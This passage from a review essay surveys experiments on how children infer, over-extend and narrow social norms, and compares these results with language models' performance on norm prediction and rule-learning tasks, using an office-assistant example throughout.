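The effect is small and brief. Even after a demonstration, children used normative language about the second puppet in only about a fifth of tasks. They may also have gone quiet because no puppet ever listened to them, although that would apply equally to both groups. The experiment doesn't show whether children abandoned the rule or narrowed it, for example by deciding that it didn't apply to puppets. Similarly, the assistant that sees "Dear Ms Ortiz" changed back to "Hi Ana" could either discard the earlier correction or learn when it applies.

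In all of these experiments except the first daxing game, the adult only modelled an action and never treated another one as wrong. *From imitation to implementation* comes closer to learning from corrections. It tested 120 two- and three-year-olds, some of whom saw an adult enforce a norm, while others only saw the action demonstrated. Children of both ages protested more against the forbidden action if they had seen the enforcement. It made no difference whether the adult had objected to the child's own action or another person's. Only the three-year-olds went on to enforce a norm about a novel action.

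The children thus learned as much when someone else was corrected as when they were corrected themselves. The language models in *NormGym* struggled to learn from sanctions on others.

### Does protest show that a child has inferred a norm?

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) argue in *Young children's protest* that protest alone doesn't show that a child has inferred a norm. A child watching the original daxing game could object for other reasons. The experimenter had said that tilting the board was wrong, so the child may be siding with an authority against Max, the disobedient puppet. The child may think Max doesn't know how to dax and needs help. Or the child may have noticed that Max said he would dax and then did something else, which breaks an expectation whether or not a rule is involved.

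Two later experiments control for the mismatch between Max's words and his actions. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) set up two places in a room. In one, familiar objects had their usual use, and in the other they belonged to a game. A third party then used the objects in the usual way, and three-year-olds protested more when this happened in the place for the game. The action was a mistake because of where it happened, not because of an announcement. In the 2011 experiment, the puppet said only "Now I have that" before acting, so its words did not conflict with its action. Brandl and colleagues accept that neither experiment has this problem, but they still list authority and helping as possible explanations for both.

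Authority is harder to rule out. The stranger with the junk gave no instructions to disobey, but a child might treat any adult's way of doing things as authoritative, and a confident adult's way more than a puzzled one's, which would fit the 2011 results just as well. *Sometimes, even three-year-olds just want to fit in with the group* (Smith, 2021) describes research at Duke University in which fitting in with a group began to matter to children at around three. That makes authority less plausible as the sole explanation in general, but doesn't rule it out for any particular protest.

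Helping seems a weaker explanation because Max's method got the block into the gutter, so he had no practical problem for the child to solve. The child might still have thought that Max wanted to learn the adult's method.

One study in the survey by Brandl and colleagues is not open to any of the three objections. In it, children told a puppet things like "You must not do that" when it violated someone's property rights. This is good evidence that three-year-olds understand some norms. But most of them will already have learned a good deal about what belongs to whom, so the study is only weak evidence that they can infer a norm from one action.

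The other main reply to the critics points to the children's wording. A child who merely expected something different might look surprised, but would have no obvious reason to say "It does not go like this." *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that between 18 and 36 months, some children may learn by trial and error that "No!", "Stop!" and "must" are "pushy words" that change what other people do. On this account, a child who sees the puppet depart from the demonstration finds the mismatch unpleasant and uses the words that usually put things right, without needing a concept of a norm. The paper also argues that children who have seen one person do something once, with no sign of anyone's approval, have no evidence that the action is even usual.

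A simple version of this account does not easily explain the accident condition, because the children had also seen the accidental action, so departures from it should have felt unfamiliar too. A defender could reply that children expect people to repeat deliberate actions but not accidental ones, so there was less of an expectation to break. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes testing the account more directly by making the puppet's "right" and "wrong" actions equally familiar and seeing whether children still object to only one of them.

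Without such a test, it is not certain that the children think people ought to act as the adult did. The experiments do suggest that one deliberate action is enough for many three-year-olds to correct departures from it, and that what they correct depends on the context and on how the adult behaved.

The wording of an objection would be even weaker evidence in a language model, which has learned from its training text how people phrase objections. It makes more sense to compare models with children by which departures they object to and which they let pass.

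### Before children can object

Younger children show parts of the same behaviour. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) taught infants a simple game-like action and found that they corrected a partner who then did it differently. The researchers were looking for an early sense of how "we" do things. Infants this age may apply that sense only to themselves and the people in the game, and come to see it as a rule for everyone later.

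Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, tested even younger children, aged 11 months. Infants of that age can't protest, so the researchers measured their pupils, which widen at surprising events. About 30 infants watched short animated stories. In one, a character knocks two balls together, a second character does the same, and the first responds happily. A third character then either knocks the balls together too or throws them in the air. The other two then either welcome this character or turn away angrily.

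The infants' pupils widened more when the group rejected a character who had conformed, or welcomed one who hadn't, than when the reaction matched the behaviour (p = 0.019, a medium to large effect). Neither an angry reaction nor an unusual action had an effect by itself, so the infants seem to have responded to the combination of action and reaction.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Köster and Hepach also predicted that infants would look longer at the unexpected endings, but found no significant difference (p = 0.257). In control films, objects moved on their own, either consistently or not, and the characters reacted to the movement. Infants' pupils did not show the same pattern during these films, which suggests that the infants weren't just linking consistency with happy faces. However, each infant saw only one control film per condition, and the analysis covered about 20 infants.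 The stories themselves also showed a character responding happily to a matching action, so infants could have learned the association while watching.

The objection about broken expectations is stronger here than it is for protest. Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that looking times and pupil responses cannot, even in principle, separate an expectation about what people will do from a view about what they should do. Köster and Hepach recognise the problem but think an implicit grasp of norms comes before the ability to protest. If infants do expect groups to turn away from those who act differently, that expectation would be useful to them whether or not it counts as a grasp of norms. A learner who has it can treat a sanction as a clue that the person sanctioned has departed from what the group does.

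### Adjusting to a new neighbourhood

Older children who arrive in an unfamiliar place have to work out how people behave there, much as a new employee does. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) simulated this situation with 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area.

The children took a slideshow tour of an invented "Neighborhood X". Fifty of them saw considerate behaviour, such as someone cleaning graffiti off a wall. The other 49 saw closely matched scenes of bad behaviour, such as someone spraying the graffiti on. The children then estimated how many people in Neighborhood X would do each of five things, such as recycle or keep a library book forever. The slideshow had shown only two of the five.

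The two groups gave very different estimates, and the difference remained when the researchers counted only behaviours the children hadn't seen. The children also played a Dictator Game, deciding how much of a prize to share with a child from Neighborhood X. Those who inferred kinder norms for the neighbourhood gave more, although nobody in the slideshow had shared anything.

At the end, the researchers asked the children for help with a tedious task. Children's views of their own neighbourhood best predicted who helped, rather than what they had just inferred about Neighborhood X. This suggests that the children generalised broadly across kinds of behaviour but little from one neighbourhood to another. An AI assistant that moved between two offices would need to do the same.

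One limitation is that Schroeder and colleagues asked what people in the neighbourhood *would* do, which is a question about what is usual. A child could have given less to someone from the unpleasant neighbourhood because its residents seemed undeserving, without thinking that any norm there allowed stinginess. The sample was also narrow, since most of the families owned their homes and 95 of the 99 children had two parents of European ancestry.

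A whole slideshow is also much more than one action, and one person's example may not be enough when the action is sharing. Schroeder and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which children aged four to eight shared more after watching two or three people share, but not after watching one person share several times. Unlike the action in the junk experiment, sharing requires the child to give something up. A person who keeps giving things away may also just be generous, whereas nobody has an obvious personal reason to push a snail shell with a stick. Several people acting alike also provide more independent evidence than one person repeating an action.

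### Children in other societies

The protest experiments of 2008, 2011 and 2015 all recruited German-speaking children, mostly from urban daycare centres and preschools, so they can't show whether three-year-olds everywhere infer a norm from one action. Research in other societies has mostly studied sharing in older children, and it focuses more on when children adopt local norms than on how little evidence they need.

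House and colleagues, as summarised by Schroeder and colleagues, studied children aged four to fifteen in six societies. They showed children a video in which a local adult called the generous choice in a Dictator Game right and the selfish choice wrong. Children in the control condition heard that both choices were OK. In all six societies, children chose the generous option more often after hearing an adult endorse it. The effect appeared between the ages of six and eight and then grew, and by ten the children's choices resembled those of local adults. The response to an explicit norm thus seems widespread, but it appears several years later than protest does in the German experiments. Some of the delay may be because children had to give up part of a prize to follow this norm, but gave up nothing when they enforced a game rule on a puppet.

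In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. Among the BaYaka, anyone who has food must share it, and others may demand some. Bandongo families treat resources as private and keep track of debts. Different norms govern exchange between the groups, so a child has to learn which norm applies to which partner.

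In a study of children aged 5 to 17 using a version of the Dictator Game, children reached adult patterns for both their own group and the other group in middle childhood. The researchers had expected them to master their own group's norms first, since they deal with the other group mainly from adolescence. Children who regularly see two sets of norms in use can apparently learn both at about the same time and keep them apart.

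The two groups seem to learn in different ways. In interviews with 66 adults, Bandongo mostly reported learning to share through instruction, and BaYaka through observation and imitation. Adults' memories of childhood are only a rough guide, but these fit Lew-Levy and colleagues' description of BaYaka life, in which people seldom single out an offender. Adults may blame a failed hunt on improper sharing, denounce selfishness in a public speech or act it out as satire, so a BaYaka child has to work out which act they mean.

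## Experiments on where children stretch a norm too far

A BaYaka child who hears a speech against selfishness has to guess which act prompted it, and may guess too broadly. Children in experiments make similar errors. They treat what a group usually does as what its members ought to do, copy steps that serve no purpose, and apply a rule to people it may not cover. Most of these experiments, like the one with the junk, involved no real norm, so "too far" can only mean further than the evidence supports. Psychologists disagree about how much the evidence supports.

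### From what people do to what they should do

Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed only in harmless ways, such as their food, games and music. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, participants then evaluated individuals who fit in with their group and those who didn't, such as a Hibble playing with toys typical of Glerks. The participants were adults and children in three age groups, from 4 to 13.

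Partington and colleagues describe a typical finding in which children aged 3 to 12 learn that members of one fictional group, Hibbles, eat red berries and members of another, Glerks, eat purple ones. Most of the children then say it is "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries. Children also tended to think it was bad when a Hibble didn't play with Hibble toys, although nobody had said that Hibbles must. This tendency declined with age, and adults did not share it.

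Roberts calls the tendency to infer what people should do from what they actually do "descriptive-to-prescriptive", and philosophers would call it an inference from "is" to "ought". In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, Roberts remembers untangling the hair of his sister's Barbie doll when a friend ran over yelling, "You play with dolls!" The friend had only described what Roberts was doing, but both boys understood it as an accusation.

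It is less clear what children mean when they call such behaviour wrong. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports experiments with 747 people, including children aged four to nine, in which children said it was wrong for members of invented kinds of animals, as well as invented groups of people, to behave unlike the rest. Animals don't have social norms to break, so some children may just mean that something is amiss, as an adult might say of a dog that miaows. But *Rethinking Norm Psychology* notes that when children disapprove of a group member's taste in music, they explain why with phrases such as "that's not allowed", which sounds more like an appeal to a rule.

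Tworek and Cimpian trace the inference to the way people explain regularities. An observer might explain why people often give roses on Valentine's Day by saying that roses are beautiful, and then easily conclude that giving roses is good. An explanation that mentioned only historical accident would not lead to that conclusion. Results from five studies with 629 children and adults fit this account. If it is right, the error doesn't depend on a special way of thinking about social groups, which would help explain why children judge animals in the same way.

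Children don't turn every regularity into a norm, though. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, told 234 American children aged six to nine that various behaviours were common or uncommon. Hearing that a behaviour was common affected the children's average ratings more than hearing it was uncommon, except when the behaviour was a matter of personal preference. The children also did not consistently revise beliefs they already held. The inference from "is" to "ought" may therefore be strongest when a child knows nothing else about the behaviour, as with Hibbles and their toys.

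Adults do this too. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey in 30 European countries that asked adults about questionable behaviours, such as paying cash to avoid taxes. The more common they thought a behaviour was, the more justifiable they tended to find it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who see nothing wrong with dodging tax may assume that everyone does it.

### Copying steps that do nothing

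Children also read too much into demonstrations. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, describe an experiment in which Horner and Whiten showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. When the box was opaque, both copied every step. When it was transparent and some of the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees dropped those steps, but the children kept them.

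Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, attribute children's copying of useless steps to mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. They trained children aged three to five to spot useless steps, such as stroking the side of a plastic jar with a feather before taking out a toy. The children then watched an adult operate unfamiliar objects, and they copied the useless steps even after being told to copy only the necessary ones. Lyons and colleagues argue that when children see an adult do something deliberately, they come to believe that the object won't work without it, which would explain why the instruction didn't help.

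Ben Kenward and colleagues instead propose that children learn a norm that people ought to include the step, whether or not it has any effect.

Children's remarks to others provide some evidence. In a review of this research, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a typical procedure in which an adult taps a box with a stick and then opens its door. If a puppet later opens the door without tapping, children often object with remarks such as "You have to knock!" This could express a rule or a causal requirement, as in "you have to turn the key" to open a lock. But the puppet opens the door anyway, so a child who cared only about cause and effect would have little reason to object.

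A better test has the adult present the same actions either as a convention ("This is how daxing is done") or as a means to an end ("Now it's your turn to open the box"). The box works identically in both cases, so children should copy the useless step equally often if a mistaken causal belief is the whole explanation. But they copy it more often when the adult presents it as a convention, and they systematically criticise others for leaving it out only in that case. They also copy it more in public, under pressure from peers, than in private.

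These results favour the norm account, at least for tasks that look like conventions. But Keupp and colleagues report a growing consensus that no single mechanism explains every case. Some children in Lyons's experiment may have misunderstood how the objects worked.

Another proposal is that children copy to bond with the person they are copying. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* describes research at Concordia University that found little over-imitation at 16 to 21 months, and no sign that a preference for the child's own group drove it. This makes bonding a less plausible origin of over-imitation, although it could still matter at later ages.

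Keupp and colleagues also think "over-imitation" is a misleading name. Kicking an object across a room is an inefficient way to tidy up, but kicking is an essential part of football. Likewise, a child who has heard "this is how daxing is done" has a reason to include the tap, because the adult has strongly suggested a norm.

Many experimenters may suggest a norm without meaning to. Evans and colleagues (2018) point out that when every demonstrator performs a useless step, and the demonstration resembles a lesson, participants may conclude that the experimenter expects them to do it too. If so, rates of over-imitation in such experiments are a poor guide to how often children copy useless steps elsewhere.

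Turner and colleagues made the demonstration less unanimous and less like a lesson. Their 44 three-year-olds watched videos in which four adults got a toy out of a device by a roundabout method, and a fifth then used a more efficient one. The roundabout method took the adults 3.6 times as long on average. Depending on the condition, the four adults reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference. The experimenter then told the children they could play with the device however they liked.

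Children preferred the group's slow method however the group had reacted. Avoiding disapproval can't explain that choice when the group had approved of the quicker method. The children may have inferred a norm, or assumed that a method used by four people was more reliable. With only 11 children in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the reactions. In *From imitation to implementation*, seeing an adult enforce a norm did make children protest more. Reactions may therefore affect what children demand of other people more than what they copy.

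### One group's rule or everyone's

The experiments with Hibbles and Glerks test whether children expect members of a group to behave like the rest of it. They do not show whether a child who sees only members of one group break a rule would conclude that the rule covers only that group or everybody.

On one view, children have an automatic group bias. Roberts and colleagues argue that as soon as children think of people as a group, they tend to treat the group's habits as rules for its members. Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes (2020) hold that children assume every norm applies only to some category of people. Supporters often add that norm learning evolved to help people coordinate within their own group.

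Rational-learning theorists think children keep a rule narrow when the evidence supports it. By the size principle, four violations from a small minority should favour a narrow rule much more strongly than four from a large majority.

Partington and colleagues tested this with 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants. In one version, 20 were Glerks and 80 were Hibbles, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video highlighted four Glerks with ribbons, one after another, each labelled "This is against the rule."

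Participants then judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule, including another Glerk with a ribbon, a Hibble with a ribbon, and Zorg, a spiky purple visitor. They also stated the rule in their own words. A second round used a different item of clothing, such as hats. The violators' group made up 80% of the island's population in another version, and 50% or 100% in versions shown only to adults.

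Ribbons were equally common in both groups, so a bias toward treating a group's habits as rules could not have produced a difference between them. Any effect of group size would have to come from how people used the evidence.

Partington and colleagues counted a trial as showing a narrow rule if the participant applied the rule to the other Glerk but not to the Hibble or Zorg. They left out trials in which the participant didn't apply the rule to the other Glerk, which were 12% of adults' trials and 22% of children's. The table gives the share of the remaining trials that showed a narrow rule.

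| Violators' group as a share of the population | Ages 5 and 6 | Ages 7 and 8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 33% | 54% |
| 80% | 15% | 18% | 43% |

Older children and adults inferred a narrow rule more often when the violators came from a minority, as the size principle predicts. The youngest children did not, and even in the 20% version they applied the rule to the Glerk, the Hibble and Zorg in 62% of trials. Each percentage for children is based on only about 30 children, so the exact figures are uncertain.

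The youngest children may have noticed more than these judgments suggest. When they stated the rule in their own words, those who gave a clear answer took the size of the group into account. Across all ages, 45% of clear answers in the 20% version named a narrow rule such as "Glerks cannot wear hats", compared with 31% in the 80% version. A few children gave an even narrower rule, saying that only certain Glerks couldn't wear hats.

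Adults also applied the rule to Zorg more often than to the Hibble (42% against 28% in the 20% version), possibly because 28 Hibbles wore ribbons in plain view and the video picked out none of them. Zorg had only just arrived, so the lack of any mention of visitors in the video was weak evidence that the rule didn't apply to them. Similarly, a lack of corrections to non-client mail is stronger evidence that a rule doesn't apply there if the supervisor reads all the mail than if they read only client mail.

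### How far people depart from the Bayesian prediction

Partington and colleagues compared these judgments with those of a Bayesian learner with equal priors. The table shows how often that learner would apply the rule to someone outside the violators' group, and how often people did.

| Violators' group as a share of the population | Bayesian learner with equal priors | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
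| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | Not tested |

In the 20% version, the figure was 66% for the five- and six-year-olds and 38% for the seven- and eight-year-olds. The older children did not differ significantly from adults.

Everyone therefore applied the rule more widely than the unbiased learner did. This could reflect an overhypothesis formed from earlier rules that applied to everyone around them, so it need not be a mistake.

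But a stronger expectation of broad rules doesn't explain the adults' answers by itself. If adults start out 70% confident that a rule is broad, Bayes' rule predicts that they will apply it to outsiders 70% of the time in the 100% version and 49% in the 80% version, which is almost exactly what they did. But the same starting confidence predicts only 13% in the 50% version and 0.4% in the 20% version, far below the 39% and 28% that Partington and colleagues observed.

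Adults may not have treated the four violations as independent random picks. In the 20% and 50% versions, their answers are closer to what the formula gives after one or two violations. The averages could also combine people who ignored the groups with people who followed the evidence closely. Partington and colleagues leave open whether people expect broad rules from the start or favour them afterwards if they still fit the evidence.

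### Group bias or good inference?

These results are hard to explain by an automatic group bias alone. Such a bias should produce narrow rules whatever the group's size, but size made a difference to adults and older children. Younger children also kept rules within groups least strictly on the island, though one might expect the opposite because they disapprove most readily when a Hibble behaves like a Glerk.

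Adults inferred a narrow rule in 19% of trials when the island had only one group, and in 43% when a second group made up a fifth of the population. This increase could be read as support for the group-bias account, but the unbiased Bayesian learner also becomes less confident in the broad rule when the second group is added. Its confidence falls from 50% to 29%, because the violations could then have come from the second group and none did.

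The two lines of research also gave participants different kinds of evidence. Roberts and colleagues told children that the two groups behaved differently, using general statements about whole groups, such as "Hibbles listen to this kind of music". Partington and colleagues showed individual violations, and their two groups dressed alike. A child who learns that Hibbles and Glerks eat different berries has a reason to think the difference between the groups matters, but a child who sees ribbons on both groups does not.

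The two studies also asked different questions. Roberts and colleagues asked about people who did not follow their own group's habits, while Partington and colleagues asked whether a rule also applied to outsiders. A child could think, without contradiction, that Glerks should eat what other Glerks eat and that nobody on the island may wear a ribbon.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, object that earlier researchers compared children's answers with random guessing. If the evidence already favours a narrow rule, a child who infers one more than half the time may just be following the evidence. From a meta-analysis covering 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, they concluded that children's norm learning was sensitive to the evidence.

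This shows only that rational learning could explain the earlier findings. In an experiment where the evidence favours a narrow rule, a child with an automatic group bias would give the same answers as a rational learner. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the evidence while keeping the groups the same, as the island experiments did.

Those experiments are also limited, because ribbons are morally neutral and the participants knew only the groups' names and appearance. Children may need to know more before they treat two groups as having separate norms. Partington and colleagues accept that group bias could still affect norm learning in real life, for example by influencing which evidence people look for or which evidence adults let children see.

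### What narrows a child's rule

Some of these errors become less common with age, but over-imitation becomes more common. Children become less likely to treat a group's habits as obligations, and between five and eight they get better at limiting a rule to one group. Children under two often leave out useless steps when they copy someone, while Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found that older preschoolers over-imitated more than younger ones. They suggest that younger children are held back by basic cognitive limits, and that children get better both at copying everything and at choosing what to copy as these limits ease.

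Damage to other people's property has a more consistent effect. In a 2016 experiment that Keupp and colleagues describe, performing the useless step sometimes destroyed a valuable item that belonged to someone else. Children copied the step significantly less often when it did. They still copied it more when the adult had presented the task as a convention than when the aim was just to get a result. They also criticised others less for leaving out the damaging step. The children seem to have still recognised the convention but made an exception to it.

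Zhao (2023) notes that children lose little or nothing by copying in almost all published imitation studies. A child who taps a box unnecessarily, for example, loses a second or two. Children might copy far less faithfully if they had to give up something they wanted.

Adults' wording can also limit how far a child extends a rule. Statements such as "girls like pink" are generic: they describe a whole category without specifying how many members they apply to. In Roberts and colleagues' research, children disapproved less of nonconformity when the experimenter said "This one listens to this kind of music" instead of talking about Hibbles in general. Other researchers told children about an invented people called Zarpies. Children who heard "Zarpies love to eat flowers" were more likely to think Zarpies are born that way than children who heard "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers".

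Adults can't always avoid generic statements, but they can correct them afterwards. They can narrow "girls like pink" to an individual by saying "this girl likes pink", or broaden it to a larger category by saying "children like pink". Researchers tested such corrections in two experiments with 497 children aged four to seven. The first experiment used invented kinds of people and animals, and the second was about gender.

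Narrowing the statement to one individual ("this girl likes pink") made children less likely to think that the category explained what its members were like. But only broadening it ("children like pink") reduced their support for gender norms. This is probably because the broader statement removes the contrast between girls and boys, so a boy who likes pink no longer departs from anything, while the narrower one leaves open what other girls and boys are supposed to like. Broadening a statement about one group to cover more people may therefore help weaken the norm based on it.

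Neither correction changed children's beliefs about whether the features were inherited, and they had mixed effects on what children predicted about other members of the category. One corrected sentence apparently does not undo everything a generic statement conveys.

Even a well-meant generic statement may reinforce the category. Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their children, aged three to five. Children whose parents made more generic statements stereotyped more, even when the statements contradicted a stereotype. They suggest that "That girl is great at soccer!" might work better than "Girls are good at soccer too!" But the study only recorded how parents already spoke, and parents who often use generic statements may also pass on stereotypes in other ways.

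## Tests that compare models with people on the same questions

Researchers have tested language models on many questions from psychology, and the results cover two abilities. A model may already know a norm because it appears often in the training text, or it may infer an unfamiliar norm from a few cases. For example, an assistant may avoid "Hi Sam!" because it was trained on many guides to business email, rather than because it learned from the supervisor's strike-out.

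### Everyday norms that models already know

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested models on ordinary American manners. They paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In the United States, 555 people each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked models to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and compared each model's error with how far each person's own ratings were from that average.

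| Model | Average error, in points | Share of people with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

These figures use estimates rounded to whole numbers because people could answer only in whole numbers. Without rounding, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 people did.

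The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they predicted the average rating while people gave their own. Someone who hates whistling in lifts, but knows that most people don't mind it, would give a low rating and seem to misjudge the norm. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be. That is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for behaviour on which people differ. The researchers suggest asking people to predict the average too, which would show how much of the models' lead comes from the difference in tasks.

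The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude and Gemini were also too low. People were probably thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models rated mumbling at the movies as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model to check the first would catch fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent.

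### Judging emails at work

Every norm in that test was one an American adult could be expected to know. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the player works in human resources at a fictional company and writes emails about five awkward situations. In one, a new engineer wants a private office, which company policy reserves for managers. GPT-4o plays the recipient and then judges whether the email achieved its goal.

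GPT-4o judged the emails and passed 23.5% of those written by people, 48% of those by Qwen 3 and 54% of those by Kimi K2. No human judged which emails should pass, so these figures may partly reflect a bias in GPT-4o toward text written by models. Length explains some of the gap. When the researchers made the models write emails as short as people's, the models' pass rates fell, though GPT-4o still mostly preferred their emails.

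Nguyen and colleagues also measured how closely different models agreed as judges, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Larger models agreed with each other more, but even the most capable pairs reached only about 0.5.

The paper contains very little evidence on whether models agree with people. Two people and one model scored four emails for empathy and formality, and the paper gives two sets of alpha values for their agreement, ranging from 0.43 to 0.62. Four emails are too few to establish much, and people could agree with a model that an email is formal but disagree about whether anyone should send it.

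One disagreement between judges shows how general taste can conflict with a local norm. Some emails told the engineer that the new job at least paid more. Weaker models rated this argument favorably, while stronger models rated it as condescending or risky, and the researchers agreed with the stronger models. But the fictional manager's briefing had presented the higher salary as compensation for having no office, so an employee could reasonably conclude that this company wanted the salary mentioned.

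### How general knowledge affects one correction

In Bayesian terms, this kind of knowledge is a prior. Suppose the assistant sends 20 client messages a week, five of them to people with open complaints, including Sam. The supervisor's strike-out fits both a rule against informal greetings to clients and a narrower rule about people with open complaints. A model with a lot of information about offices might give the client rule a prior of 95%, since many firms are formal with clients and few have a special greeting policy for complaints.

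The table gives the probability of the complaint rule if the supervisor corrects violations at random and every correction happens to go to someone with a complaint.

| Corrections | Equal priors | Prior of 95% for the client rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| One | 80% | 17% |
| Two | 94% | 46% |
| Three | 98% | 77% |

Whether the prior helps depends on the office's norm, which the model can't determine in advance. If the norm is about clients, the model with the prior gives the right rule a probability of 83% after one correction, compared with 20% for a model with equal priors. If the norm is about complaints, the same prior slows learning, and the model needs three corrections before it favours the right rule.

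A strong default can also affect what a model writes after it has been given instructions. Nguyen and colleagues asked a small version of Qwen 3 to rewrite model-written emails to be as cold and casual as possible, and it failed. It did better when the prompt included curt emails by people as examples. An office where everyone writes two blunt lines might therefore do better to show an assistant some real messages than to describe the style, although this result comes from one model.

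More capable models seem to have less trouble following a norm than finding it. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the hidden norm in their simulated communities, the share of attempts in which it both completed the task and followed the norm rose to 90.7%.

### Learning a plural from nine nouns

To see how a model learns, researchers need a rule it can't already know, such as one from an invented language. Psychologists have already tested children and adults on invented languages. Kathryn Schuler, Charles Yang and Elissa Newport taught people nine made-up nouns, such as "mawg" and "tomber". Some took the regular plural ending "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The learners then had to form the plurals of six new nouns.

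In one condition, five nouns were regular and four were exceptions. In the other, three were regular and six were exceptions. The researchers were testing Yang's tolerance principle, which predicts that learners will extend a rule covering N words to new words only if it has at most N ÷ ln N exceptions. For nine nouns, the limit is about 4.1, so learners should extend the rule when there are four exceptions but not when there are six.

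In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3-mini. The table gives the share of new nouns that received "-ka".

| Learner | Five regular, four exceptions | Three regular, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| *Share of plurals in the training examples that ended in "-ka"* | *75.5%* | *59.2%* |

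Children almost always used the rule when it had few enough exceptions and mostly abandoned it when it had too many. Adults used the ending about as often as they had heard it, and the small difference between their two conditions was not statistically significant.

The o3-mini model behaved like the adults. It used "-ka" at rates very close to those in its examples, and its runs varied as the adults did, with some using "-ka" every time and others hardly at all. GPT-4o matched neither group. Its use of the ending dropped sharply when exceptions outnumbered regular nouns, as children's did, but it never applied the rule consistently, even when the rule had enough support. When Ma and Xu asked afterwards what patterns it had noticed, GPT-4o did not identify "-ka" as the regular ending in any run. They did not test the models statistically against the children, so GPT-4o's resemblance to them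 is only rough.

The distinction matters for norms because a norm applies to every relevant person. Suppose an office uses "Dear" for five clients and a different personal greeting for each of the other four. A learner that behaved like the children would use "Dear" for every new client, while one that matched frequencies would arbitrarily use it for only some of them. The frequency-matching pattern might fairly summarise past emails, but nobody in the office would recognise it as a rule.

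Ma and Xu's other experiments show that the same model can generalise very differently depending on the task. In one, models read 24 sentences in an invented language and then judged whether new ones were correct. People quickly learned the word order, but o3-mini undergeneralised severely, rejecting nearly every new sentence. In many runs it explained that a correct sentence had to match one it had already seen. In another experiment, models judged strings of letters one at a time and were told after each whether they were right, much as an assistant might be by a purely evaluative correction. Both models improved over 120 strings and found the simpler grammar easier, as people had in the original experiment.

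### Learning what "wudsy" means

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) studied more complicated rules, using data that other researchers had collected from people. Participants saw small sets of shapes that varied in size and colour, and guessed which ones were "wudsy". After each set, they learned the right answers. The rule might be "blue" or "blue or small, but not both", or it might depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". There were 112 rules, and people saw about 75 objects for each. Models received the same sets as text, with each object described in a phrase such as "medium blue rectangle".

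By the last quarter of the objects, people labelled 83.5% correctly, compared with 84.0% for the small open model Gemma-7B and 81.3% for GPT-4. Similar scores don't show that people and models learned in the same way, so Loo and colleagues also checked whether people and models tended to give the same answers for each object, including the same mistakes. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers to some lists of objects and tested it on different lists. The tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best Bayesian models of this task.

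The fit is impressive, but the model was trained to achieve it. An earlier study found that GPT-4, without such tuning, explained only about 42% of the variation in people's answers. When Loo and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemma-7B on the correct answers, it labelled more objects correctly but explained only 57.6% of the variation. Training can therefore make a model better at finding rules but less like a person, or the reverse.

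The fit also depended on which concepts the rules used. It held up on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of training, which combined familiar concepts in new ways. Tuning made almost no difference on rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, a concept absent from the training.

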